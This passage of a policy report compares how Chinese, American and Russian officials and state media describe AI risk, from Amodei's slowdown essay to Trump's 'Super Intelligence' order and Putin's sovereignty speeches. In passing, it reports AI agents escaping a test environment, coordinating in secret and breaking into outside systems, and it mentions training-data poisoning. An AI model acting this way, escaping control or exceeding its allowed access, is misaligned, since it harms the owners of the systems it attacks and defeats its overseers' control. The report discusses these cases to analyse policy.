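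The report's remedy is cooperation, described in a line under the headline as "the only path forward". As an example, Chen cites a speech by Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, about helping countries share AI's benefits and closing the gap between rich and poor. Training and access would help countries that lack AI, but they would not stop a model from breaking into someone else's computers. Chen proposes no incident reporting, testing or limits on what companies may build. The report thus takes its problem from the shared-danger frame, its culprit from the containment frame and its remedy from the development frame.

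### Who profits from the warning?

Global Times' earlier report on Amodei's essay focuses on his motives. Its reporters counted 12 mentions of China in the essay. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told them that cheap Chinese open models threaten Anthropic's business and that restrictions would protect it. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, argued that AI companies gain from exaggerating their products' power and danger, because a company that seems to control the fate of civilisation becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation and keeps out competitors.

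Much of this criticism is also common in the West. Global Times quoted sceptics from the BBC and The Atlantic, and Guancha reported a remark by David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, that OpenAI and Anthropic could slow down by themselves if they really thought their models were dangerous. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

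A company's commercial interest is a good reason to check its claims, but it does not make them false. Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into other people's systems is hard to explain as marketing alone, since it also exposes the company to lawsuits and regulation. Liu himself added that long-term risks deserve serious attention.

Two days later, Global Times took the suspicion further. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) reported that American executives who want to slow AI development and politicians who refuse are both trying to contain China. Ma Jihua predicted that "no company will actually slow down". Li Yong, of a Chinese trade association, called talk of runaway AI a "packaged narrative for capital" and an excuse for companies whose huge investments had not brought them an overwhelming lead.

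Chen's experts had criticised politicians for neglecting safety out of fear of China, while Qi's criticised executives for raising safety concerns out of the same fear. If neglecting safety and voicing concern about it both count as containment, no American proposal could show good faith unless it came with an end to the chip controls.

The suspicion predates the September essay. In May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper saying that "democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead" in AI. In one of its two scenarios for 2028, the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead and writes the rules. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) dismissed the paper as lobbying, said that advising the government on containing China was not the company's role, and advised Anthropic to cut its prices instead. The policy paper had given Anthropic's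 critics good material, and by September Chinese editors could readily interpret whatever Amodei wrote next as more lobbying.

On 17 September the Russian state outlet Sputnik also covered the story in *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), whose summary repeats the opening of the Global Times report almost word for word.

Officials used milder language than the newspapers. In the remarks that Chinese and foreign media quoted, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun criticised "vicious competition" without accusing Amodei of a plot. The commerce ministry was harsher. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that the ministry called the essay further proof that the United States seeks "technological hegemony in AI", and said it was treating a personal blog post like White House policy. That would be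 a serious misreading, since Trump rejected Amodei's idea a day after it appeared. But the ministry may not have been talking about the essay. The Associated Press reported a similar complaint, about an American "monopoly of the AI industry", as the ministry's answer to an official American warning about distillation.

### The same pattern in other outlets

Beijing Review, a state magazine for foreign readers, had described safety rules as a weapon a year earlier. Lan (2025), in *AI*, begins with a warning from China's Ministry of State Security about data poisoning, in which attackers corrupt the text used to train a model. Lan cites research in which harmful output rose by 11.2 percent when false text made up 0.01 percent of the training data. The ministry also feared that AI could run a "war of cognition" by itself, from collecting data to choosing targets for its messages.

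Lan then discusses American lawmakers who wanted to put kill switches and tracking devices in AI chips. Lan argues that when a major power uses AI security to contain others, the security the whole world needs becomes "unattainable". Lan mentions that China's internet regulator had summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over security risks, but does not ask whether Beijing might also be using AI security against a rival. Like Chen, Lan presents the danger as real and says foreign rivalry prevents a solution.

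A later opinion piece in Beijing Review, Ahmed Moustafa's *Charting global governance for Ai* (2026), focuses less on catastrophe and portrays Western companies themselves as the danger. Moustafa asks who will write the rules of the AI age. Most of the harms he describes involve fake pornography and disinformation, and one example concerns Grok, the assistant on Elon Musk's platform X. He presents Chinese open models as part of a "counteroffensive".

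Liao Fan, who directs the Institute of World Economics and Politics at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, offered more practical ideas in Guangming Daily, a newspaper under the Party's Central Committee. According to ChinaTechNews' *Treat AI Like Nukes* (2026), Liao distinguished flaws in AI systems from the threat of criminals and terrorists using open models to launch cyberattacks or make dangerous materials. He suggested that governments learn from nuclear non-proliferation and set up ways to monitor and share information about such misuse. He also wanted China and the United States to set clear red lines.

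Liao still uses the containment frame, criticising "small yards and high fences", an allusion to Washington's own description of its export controls, and asking regulators to stop expanding the definition of national security. This makes non-proliferation an awkward model for Liao. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids all other members from acquiring them, so it locks in an advantage, as Chinese writers accuse Washington of trying to do with AI. Liao avoids part of this difficulty by applying the idea to criminals and terrorists, not to states.

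ChinaTechNews says in its full headline that "Beijing Demands UN Controls". But Liao is a scholar who was suggesting that governments explore an idea, which is much weaker than an official demand.

### Do Chinese readers hear more about the danger?

The Chinese text of the "Cold War playbook" commentary, as reposted by the official newspaper Beijing Daily in *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), agrees that rapid progress has brought security risks, ethical problems and a "crisis" of technological loss of control, which all humanity faces. Foreign readers were likely to miss this admission. The commentary's word for loss of control, *shikong*, is the same one Xi used in Shanghai. Immediately after the admission, the commentary accuses Amodei of politicising a technical problem.

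Neither of the two main news agency reports in English included that sentence. The Associated Press quoted the passage about containment. The Reuters report, published in The Straits Times as *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), quoted a later warning that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control". A reader of either report could easily conclude that Global Times mentioned the danger only as an argument against excluding China.

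Hu Xijin, a former editor of Global Times who now writes personal commentaries, was much more alarmed. In a commentary on 13 September, Hu told Chinese readers that about 700 agents had broken out of OpenAI's test environment, exchanged 70,000 messages on a secret board and attacked outside systems. By Hu's account, the agents had been working together for almost two months when the company stepped in. Hu also wrote that AI was becoming self-aware and showing signs of betraying humans, which goes beyond anything Chen reported in English.

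The next day, Hu (2026) accepted in *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (roughly, "Amodei wants to turn the AI slowdown into a cage for China's AI") that Amodei sincerely wanted to remove the risk, and called loss of control imminent. But both commentaries presented the danger as American. Hu compared American AI to a huge, expensive head on a weak body, and said Chinese AI had grown up healthily in factories and hospitals. Hu also dismissed as nonsense the idea that China's open models could be harder to control because anyone can modify them, though China's own regulators had warned about the misuse of open models a year earlier.

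Guancha also published outside warnings, including a Reuters commentary arguing that AI may already have begun to slip out of control. These Chinese pieces describe more danger than most of the English ones, but the sample is small and compares commentary with news. Exceptions include Chen's list of incidents, which was in English, and a Chinese article on the business site Huxiu, which was mostly about money.

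Huxiu's *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026) likens American calls to slow AI development to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in Chinese history at which the host planned to murder his guest. In the article's account, if China refuses to slow down, Americans can accuse it of shirking responsibility for global safety. If it agrees, the slowdown may depend on model tests, monitoring of computing power and third-party verification. Existing American industry standards could then become the template for international rules and limit China's ability to catch up.

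This may be the most important Chinese objection for safety negotiations, because it casts doubt on verification, including the embedded evaluators that Amodei considers essential to any agreement. It is also more reasonable than the claim that the danger is fake, since whoever writes a test has some influence over who passes.

Censorship and patriotic editing do not explain all of this distrust. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translated a personal blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, that went viral in the same week. Liu expected AI to match his work within a year and felt forced to keep racing. He wanted the best AI to be open and cheap for everyone, and wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. He also cut short a remark about communism in case the censors objected, which suggests that they did not commission the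 post.

### What China offers instead

Chinese officials answer Western proposals with their own. Xi announced the first, the Global AI Governance Initiative, in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The containment frame already appears in its opposition to forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI.

| Proposal | On danger | On access and power |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Keep AI under human control; test and grade systems by risk | Equal rights to develop AI; no exclusive groups or technological monopolies |
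| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Assess risks, share information about threats, prepare for emergencies | Build infrastructure, support open models, train people in poorer countries |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | General appeals for ethical and beneficial AI | Training, joint projects and shared technology |
| Position paper to the UN, July 2026 | A global system for testing the cybersecurity risk of large models | Free choice of AI suppliers; no country forced to take sides |

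The World AI Cooperation Organization is the only institution among these. Twenty-nine countries, about 15 percent of the UN's members, signed the agreement to create it at the Shanghai conference where Xi gave his July keynote. Asia Times (2026) reported partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South. That count would fit if China is the twenty-ninth founder, and the mix of countries suggests that few rich democracies joined.

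State media have said much more about the organisation's ideals than about its powers. In Global Times' *Beyond competition* (2026), one scholar credits the organisation with rejecting "technological barriers and zero-sum games". Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, proposed a network of AI schools and research centres under it. China separately promised cooperation centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. These projects could be valuable to the countries involved, but none requires anyone to inspect a laboratory, investigate an incident or restrain a dangerous model. The organisation also could not set limits for most of the leading companies without the United States.

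The position paper contains the most concrete safety proposal. *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026) reported that China submitted it to the first meeting of a new UN body on the security of information technology. The position paper calls for a global standard and a testing system for the cybersecurity risk of large AI models, and asks states not to damage each other's critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. It also opposes "digital intelligence hegemony", so the accusation against Washington appears in an official document as well as in newspapers, though the document does not name Washington.

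The testing proposal suggests that Beijing does not object to testing itself. Huxiu's article portrays American-designed model tests as a trap, while China's diplomats call for tests under the UN. The remaining disagreement is over who writes and runs the tests. However, the official proposal covers only cybersecurity, and Tao and Sun do not say whether companies would have to open their models to foreign testers.

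### A bid for influence?

Critics see these offers as a campaign for influence. David Bandurski, director of the China Media Project, analysed the front page of the People's Daily from 17 August (China Media Project, 2026). It had two matching columns, like the paired lines of a traditional Chinese couplet. The left column carried a promise of safe and fair AI for Chinese citizens, and the right carried a promise to help the Global South catch up. Bandurski reads the pairing as a claim that China's approach to AI is legitimate both at home and abroad. He adds that it hides a political drawback, which is that this future is handed down to citizens who have little chance to argue about it.

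State media's own boasting supports Bandurski's view. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) presents China's technological strength as the foundation of its role in governance. It celebrates the world's largest open model, the world's largest collection of AI patents and progress towards independence in chips. The newspaper that published it accuses Americans of a race mentality, but also ranks China's achievements against those of other countries.

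China replies that Western governments formed their own exclusive groups first, and the record largely supports this. The G7 wrote an international code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. The network of AI safety institutes that the United States launched in 2024 had ten founding members, including Kenya and Singapore but not China. That year, a UN advisory body found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Amodei's second step would create another such group. The main exception is the Bletchley summit, to which the British government invited China despite criticism at home.

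American policy has also given other countries reason to worry about losing access to American AI. Tao and Sun cite a Reuters report that on 12 June 2026 the Trump administration moved to block people outside the United States from using Anthropic's most advanced models, on national security grounds. Anthropic abruptly suspended the models worldwide, and European lawmakers renewed their calls for digital independence. A government whose hospitals or cyber defences relied on those models would see the risk of depending on American companies even without Global Times pointing it out.

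Beijing may be right about who was left out even if it also wants influence. The same is true of Anthropic's claims about the danger and its interest in winning customers. The position paper's testing system would be a good way to judge how serious Beijing is about its offer, because Chinese companies would have to submit their own models to it.

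## How does the United States government describe AI risk?

American officials had been rejecting global governance of AI for ten months when China proposed a UN testing system for AI models in July 2026. Less than three years earlier, an American president had put safety first in AI policy.

### From safety to dominance

The first of eight principles in President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was that AI "must be safe and secure" (Federal Register, 2023). Biden required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, and the Commerce Department created an AI Safety Institute to study how such tests should work. Biden also wanted the United States to lead in AI and restricted sales of advanced chips to China, so the description of AI as a race did not begin with his successor. But he treated safety as necessary for the country to benefit from AI.

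President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and signed his own three days later. Its stated policy, in the Federal Register (2025), was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security.

Vice President JD Vance presented the change to foreign leaders at a summit in Paris that February. In *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*, he said that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". An Associated Press report in The Journal quotes him as saying it would be "won by building". He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, and mocked a speech that his predecessor, Kamala Harris, had given at an earlier summit.

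Vance left some room for safety concerns. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), a sympathetic commentary, quotes him saying he did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window". In a passage transcribed in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he also accused "hostile foreign adversaries" of using AI to rewrite history, watch users and censor speech, and promised to block them. A danger blamed on foreign adversaries fits easily into the framing of AI as a race, because the remedy is to stay ahead and keep the technology away from the rival.

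In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The new name dropped "safety", but the centre kept much of the institute's work. Lutnick's department told it to evaluate models for demonstrable risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons.

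The AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, also combines talk of competition with concern about risk. It says that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards", but acknowledges that the inner workings of the most advanced systems are "poorly understood". It calls for research into interpreting and controlling such systems, government testing for national security risks, and better screening of DNA orders. A foreign diplomat who had heard only Vance's speech would not have expected these concerns or proposals.

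### "We totally reject"

The administration's main spokesman on AI abroad is Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In his first public remarks after the Senate confirmed him, he accused Biden of leading with a "spirit of fear", as Mathews (2025) reported in *Trump’s tech and science policy chief*. In September 2025 he told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected all efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

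The United Nations' account of the debate, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, records two US arguments. The first was that broad regulation stifles innovation and encourages centralisation, which makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". The second was that ideological fixations on "so-called 'existential risks'", social equity and "climate catastrophism" endangered progress.

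The first reason is an argument about safety, because an authority with power over every advanced AI system could abuse that power. Anyone who fears catastrophe should take that risk seriously. The second reason is weaker. People can disagree about equity because they have different values, but the claim that AI could escape control is a prediction that evidence can support or weaken. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, had told the same meeting that scientists still do not know how to design AI systems that will not harm people. The UN's account includes no reply from Kratsios on that point.

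Most other countries wanted more cooperation. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes the United States as alone in pushing back, and says Kratsios's remarks suggest scepticism about voluntary compacts as well as UN rules. In a 2025 statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the United States called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive", though it offered to work with other countries to foster innovation.

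Trump was less hostile to international arrangements that would use AI than to those that would regulate it. During the same General Assembly session, he promised a "trusted AI verification system" to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, according to PANews, a news site citing NBC News.

Kratsios (2026) made the case at greater length in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, delivered in New Delhi in February 2026. He welcomed the fact that successive summits had replaced "safety" in their titles, first with "action" and then with "impact", but suspected that the change was cosmetic. He said UN forums still had "a general atmosphere of fear". As a historical warning, he cited nuclear power, which he described as a source of abundance that countries had abandoned.

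The comparison is partly fair, since fear of accidents did hold back a fairly clean source of energy. But nuclear power has never been lightly regulated. Governments license every reactor, and international inspectors check that states do not divert fuel to weapons.

Kratsios also borrowed the development frame, arguing that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He offered these countries loans, volunteers to help them install American systems, and technology that they would own. "They build it; it's yours," he said of American companies. China's diplomats make a similar promise to largely the same countries, and each government tells them that the other's approach would leave them dependent.

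### How hackers brought danger back

US officials sounded more worried about AI in 2026, mainly because of cybersecurity. Anthropic's Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent talked about keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, which include criminals and terrorists.

Bessent's wording is useful for diplomacy because it blames neither Washington nor Beijing. Chinese regulators and scholars had already raised the same danger. American negotiators could discuss it without questioning the AI race, and Chinese negotiators could do so without accepting American leadership.

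On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its opening resembles the administration's language from the year before. The United States leads, Trump wrote, because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". He then told agencies to strengthen their defences against attacks that use AI. The Congressional Research Service's summary for Congress, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes AI in the order as both a strategic asset and "an emerging attack vector". The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), mentions protecting critical infrastructure and remaining the global leader in the same sentence.

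Trump also encouraged developers to let the government and some operators of critical infrastructure use advanced models for 30 days before release. Defenders with early access can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the models. The White House thus acknowledged the danger but shortened the time defenders would have to prepare. Earlier drafts had given them 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) presents this as an attempt to foster innovation while addressing fears of AI-enabled cyberattacks.

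### "Hoax" and guardrails

Trump was much more dismissive about AI escaping human control. On 13 September, the day after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, he accused unnamed "negative forces" of predicting things that would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (PBS News, 2026) reports that he acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no details, and said he did not want to give up America's edge over China.

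A day later Trump was blunter, calling fear of "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a hoax, according to an Axios passage reposted in *Trump Says He Is the Only Guardrail Needed for AI* (Corky, 2026). The same statement included the line "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Global Times used against him. He had promised guardrails, but *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (ABC News, 2026) reported that he considered himself a sufficient guardrail.

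On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for controlling AI. He promised to keep racing to be the undisputed leader in AI (Datoc, 2026, *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*). He conceded that every major technology "brings challenges", but argued against the warnings about AI by saying they came from the same people who had said that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years.

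The argument is factually wrong. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) traced the 12 years to a 2018 UN report on when warming might pass 1.5 degrees Celsius. That report did not predict that everyone would die. The people warning about AI were also different. The next day, the Security Council heard from Bengio, Amodei, and the chief executives of OpenAI and Hugging Face. According to Xinhua, all four thought that AI's rapid progress brought risks and regulatory challenges. Three of them run American AI companies and have a financial interest in the industry's growth.

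In Borenstein's report, Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, criticised both UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Trump. He thought Guterres had turned the issue into science fiction by talking about killer robots, while Trump had made it a non-issue. Hoffmann wanted a debate about which mechanisms would keep powerful systems under control.

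Kratsios told the Security Council that rapid progress was no reason to pause. But he also described American work on testing models, coordinating cybersecurity and prosecuting harmful uses, according to a legal summary, Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Trump's "hoax" post is therefore only part of American policy, but it still matters because he can revoke the June order, and few officials will want to defend an agreement about a danger he has called imaginary.

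### What the word "super" changes

On 29 September Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order that requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". Agencies must also "not acknowledge" the older terms in any applicable setting, according to the passage quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026).

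The order changes very little else. It applies to new letters, websites, reports and policy documents, and sets no deadline for the switch. Laws keep the term "artificial intelligence", and agencies do not have to rewrite existing regulations and contracts. Trump's lawyers borrowed the existing legal definition of AI for "super intelligence", as Dickey explained in *AI by any other name?*. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, so it includes spam filters.

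The definition could still change. Trump gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to draft legislation that would define super intelligence and perhaps revise the definition of AI. Only Congress could enact that legislation.

Trump said the new name better captures the technology's "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities", as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Politico saw a political motive, describing a rebranding "amid calls to rein in its development", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026). Technology executives signed a separate voluntary accord with the White House on the same day, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

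"Superintelligence" was an odd choice of word if the purpose was to reassure people. Researchers have long used it to mean a system far beyond human ability, which is what many of them fear most. On 4 December Trump seemed to notice the problem. "Sometimes it might be too super," he said, according to Giella. "We have to be a little bit careful with that."

The practical difficulty is greatest in international talks. If American diplomats reject controls on "super intelligence", they are rejecting controls on all AI, but a foreign listener may think they mean only machines cleverer than people. News agencies have already reported the American position in different terms. Anadolu's headline on Kratsios's September speech, *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* (2026), used a Turkish phrase meaning "super artificial intelligence",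 while Xinhua's Chinese report had him talking about "frontier AI technology". Readers in Ankara and Beijing could get different ideas of what the United States had refused to control.

Conversely, a treaty that banned "superintelligence" would also ban spam filters if it used the term as American agencies do. As with "loss of control", negotiators could avoid the confusion by naming specific behaviours.

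Agencies have been slow to adopt the term "Super Intelligence" consistently. Giella found a State Department page that promotes an initiative on "Super Intelligence" but then uses "AI" four times. Six of the 12 projects in one Energy Department announcement had "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

### How officials can race towards a danger

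American officials describe AI both as a prize the country must win and as a threat to its power grid. They can do this with little difficulty because they sort dangers by who is to blame.

| Danger | Who is to blame | Usual American remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks that use AI | Criminals and hostile states | Stronger defences and early access to models |
| Surveillance and censorship | Authoritarian governments | Deny them American technology |
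| Biological and chemical weapons | Terrorists and hostile states | Test models and screen DNA orders |
| Concentrated power over AI | International bodies and regulators | National rules |
| AI escaping its developers' control | No outsider | Some research and testing, but no slowdown |

The first three dangers come from enemies, and better American technology helps against them. The fourth comes from people who want to regulate AI. Only the last could come from an American company doing its best to win, and the obvious remedy would be to develop AI more slowly. Trump uses his harshest language about people who warn of this last danger.

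The US government describes AI as a race in formal texts as well as speeches. TRT World's *Trump signs executive order creating 'Genesis Mission' AI initiative* reports that Trump described the United States as being in a decisive technological race in the order that created the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. In another order, which the White House published in December 2025, he linked leadership in AI to "dominance across many domains" and called Biden's order an attempt to "paralyze" the industry.

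Trump gave a more candid account of the conflict in May 2026, when he said that guardrails are hard to agree on while countries are competing. Unlike calling the danger a hoax, this implies that guardrails would be worth having and that rivalry is the obstacle. A government that believes this has a bargaining problem, and governments have solved such problems before. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties during the cold war while they were still rivals.

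The difficulty is real, but the remark leaves out how much his own government shapes the competition. When American officials say that whoever wins AI wins everything, they add to the difficulty, because even a small limit then looks like a large sacrifice and any rival that proposes one looks dishonest.

### Dissent in Washington

Congress has never fully shared the administration's view. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. Two months later Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced models for government testing, including tests for loss of control. Neither party's leaders made such bills a priority, and Speaker Johnson still declined to take the lead in September 2026.

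Democrats won both houses in the November midterms, and their language is already different. Giella reported that Representative Ted Lieu of California guaranteed that from 2027 Congress would use the term SI only for models close to or past "the high bar of super intelligence". His point was about accuracy, and he left open how to regulate such models. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, went much further in early December, declaring AI a national emergency and asking Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

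It is too early to say which of these positions is closer to the new majority's. Lieu and Sanders both took AI's dangers more seriously than Trump did, but disputing vocabulary is a much smaller step than seeking a ban. Any law would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

The argument over selling chips to China cuts across party lines. Republicans such as John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, want tighter controls because advanced chips would help China's army and its AI companies. Lutnick argued the opposite in July 2025, saying the United States should sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. That December, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in exchange for 25 percent of the revenue.

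Both camps claim to be winning the race, and neither usually discusses whether more computing power in China would make AI more dangerous for everyone. Washington's willingness to sell China powerful chips complicates the Chinese accusation of containment, since a government that was simply using safety to hold China back would have little reason to sell them. It also weakens any American claim that the export controls exist for safety, because Washington has shown it will relax them for money and market share.

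Kratsios treats loosening export controls on friendlier countries as a matter of respect. In New Delhi he reminded his hosts that Trump had repealed Biden's chip export rule, which had put India in a "second tier".

### Is leadership a safety policy?

The administration rarely sets out its safety argument in one place, but its officials have made most of its points separately. The argument is that if China led in AI, the world's AI systems would spread surveillance and censorship. If the United States leads, it will set the standards, its companies will build secure products, and its agencies will be the first to see dangerous abilities in AI systems. On this view, US leadership would also make a global regulator unnecessary, which would remove one route to tyranny.

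The argument works best for cyberattacks. As long as American companies build the strongest models, American defenders can try them before foreign attackers have anything as good. The 30 days of early access depend on that lead and on the companies' goodwill, since Trump only encouraged them to cooperate. Defenders lose the advantage once a rival releases an equally capable open model.

A lead protects much less against loss of control. The OpenAI and Claude models that broke into other organisations' systems were American, and the country with the most advanced AI is likely to face this kind of failure first. Amodei wanted to use the lead to slow down, which would give extra time for safety work. Trump and Kratsios want the lead but reject the pause, so they would not gain that time.

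The Action Plan says the leader in AI will set standards for the world, but Kratsios promised India that the United States would not impose global standards. If he meant it, American leadership will not make foreign users any safer, and if he did not, American companies and officials would be doing the centralised rule-making that he condemns at the UN. The promise of ownership ("it's yours") also looks doubtful, because four months later the administration moved to block people outside the United States from Anthropic's most advanced models.

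Kratsios's evidence for American leadership was mostly commercial. He cited the market value of American companies, nearly $700 billion in planned infrastructure spending in one year, and a billion users, more than three quarters of them abroad. He also claimed that American services were more robust and secure than their competitors. But a large number of users is not evidence that developers can control what they build, and a fault in a popular model would reach more people.

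The administration has a better case against governing AI through the UN, which cannot compel the United States or China to stop training a model. Ian Bremmer, president of the consultancy Eurasia Group, told Borenstein that AI might be one of the most meaningful issues for the UN to take on, but that the UN's power was limited. A weak global body could also give governments an excuse to do nothing themselves.

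That is a reason to doubt one institution, but it does not make American leadership a substitute for agreement. Kratsios objects to "centralized control", and two governments could warn each other about an escaped AI agent, or share information about terrorists who misuse models, without giving anyone control. Bessent's concern about non-state actors is a reason for a deal of this kind, and the administration's rejection of global governance does not rule it out.

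## How do Russia's government and state media describe AI risk?

The best-known Russian statement about AI dates from 1 September 2017, when President Vladimir Putin told students that whoever led in the field would "become the ruler of the world". Western writers have quoted the line ever since as evidence of a race. In the rest of the remark, which gets less attention, Putin said that AI brought threats that were hard to predict and that he did not want anyone to have a monopoly. He said that if Russia took the lead, it would share the technology with the world, as it did with nuclear power.

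On 26 November 2026, Vladimir Putin spoke at AI Journey, a conference that the state-controlled bank Sber organises every year. According to Infox, a small Russian news site, he warned that the countries leading in AI would be masters of the world, and reminded the audience that he had said so ten years earlier (he said it in 2017). Only six weeks before the speech, one of his deputy foreign ministers had criticised Donald Trump for wanting to "win the AI race".

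### Dependence comes first

Russia's official documents on AI focus more on catching up with the leaders than on catastrophic risk. The national AI strategy that Putin approved in October 2019 predicted that the leading players would entrench their dominance and put up barriers against everyone else, so it made technological sovereignty a principle of Russian policy. It also ruled out using AI to harm people deliberately.

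Officials revised the strategy in February 2024, after Russia had invaded Ukraine and Western governments had cut off Russia's supply of advanced chips. They added restrictions by "unfriendly" states to the list of challenges. They aimed to raise supercomputing capacity from 0.073 exaflops in 2022 to at least one exaflop (a billion billion calculations a second) by 2030. A single American machine, Frontier, had already passed that mark. They also wanted 80 percent of citizens to trust AI, up from 55 percent. In setting that target, they treated public distrust mainly as an obstacle to adoption.

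In November 2026 Putin proposed another update to Russia's AI strategy. Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) describes the existing strategy as running through 2036, but the 2019 decree set 2030 as the end date. The Russian wording in the newspaper Izvestia can also mean that Putin wants the new version to last until 2036.

His AI Journey speeches have changed in the same way as the strategy. In 2023 he complained that Western search engines and language models ignored or "cancelled" Russian culture. In 2025 he called critical dependence on foreign AI unacceptable and said that Russia's sovereignty, including over its values, was at stake. In 2026 he said that Russia must never be in a position where someone "presses a button" and everything stops working. According to the newspaper Kommersant, he considered it no less dangerous that outsiders might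 secretly use the software for their own purposes. He recalled that "partners" had "simply left" and put Russian businesses in difficulty.

Putin told the audience, "You all understand what this is connected with." Microsoft, Oracle and SAP suspended sales in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Putin presented the suppliers' departure as the problem and did not mention the invasion that prompted it. It is still reasonable to fear that a foreign supplier could cut off access, as Anthropic's suspension of its best models in June 2026 showed.

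Putin also said that a model trained on foreign values "imperceptibly" passes them on to millions of people. The effect is real, because language models absorb attitudes from their training text. He proposed that scientific and cultural institutions digitise more material so that developers could train models in Russian values. But if officials decide which values count as Russian, they are only replacing a foreign bias with their own. Chinese regulators' concern for "ideological security" raises the same problem.

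He also applied the idea of sovereignty to safety, saying that Russia must itself decide the "requirements for safety, quality and behavior" of its models. Most governments would say something similar, and this position does not rule out an international agreement, but it suggests that Russia would not welcome foreign testers.

Putin was less worried about being behind. He argued that having the latest generation of AI does not guarantee technological superiority, that the most advanced models keep getting more expensive, and that banks financing them could lose money. Many Western investors have the same doubts, but the argument is also convenient for Putin because Russia cannot legally buy the best chips.

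### Does Putin worry about losing control?

Most of the harm Putin described comes from how people use AI. The state news agency RIA Novosti quotes him saying that AI can greatly amplify people's abilities, but also their mistakes and "ill intent". He said that AI incidents had already multiplied around the world. According to Vesti, the news site of Russia's state broadcasting company, he also said specialists were calling October 2026 "black October" because of a sharp rise in cyberattacks that used AI. He wanted to protect the state, critical infrastructure, citizens and businesses, but without "excessive prohibitions", because he thought it was obvious that nobody could block the technology.

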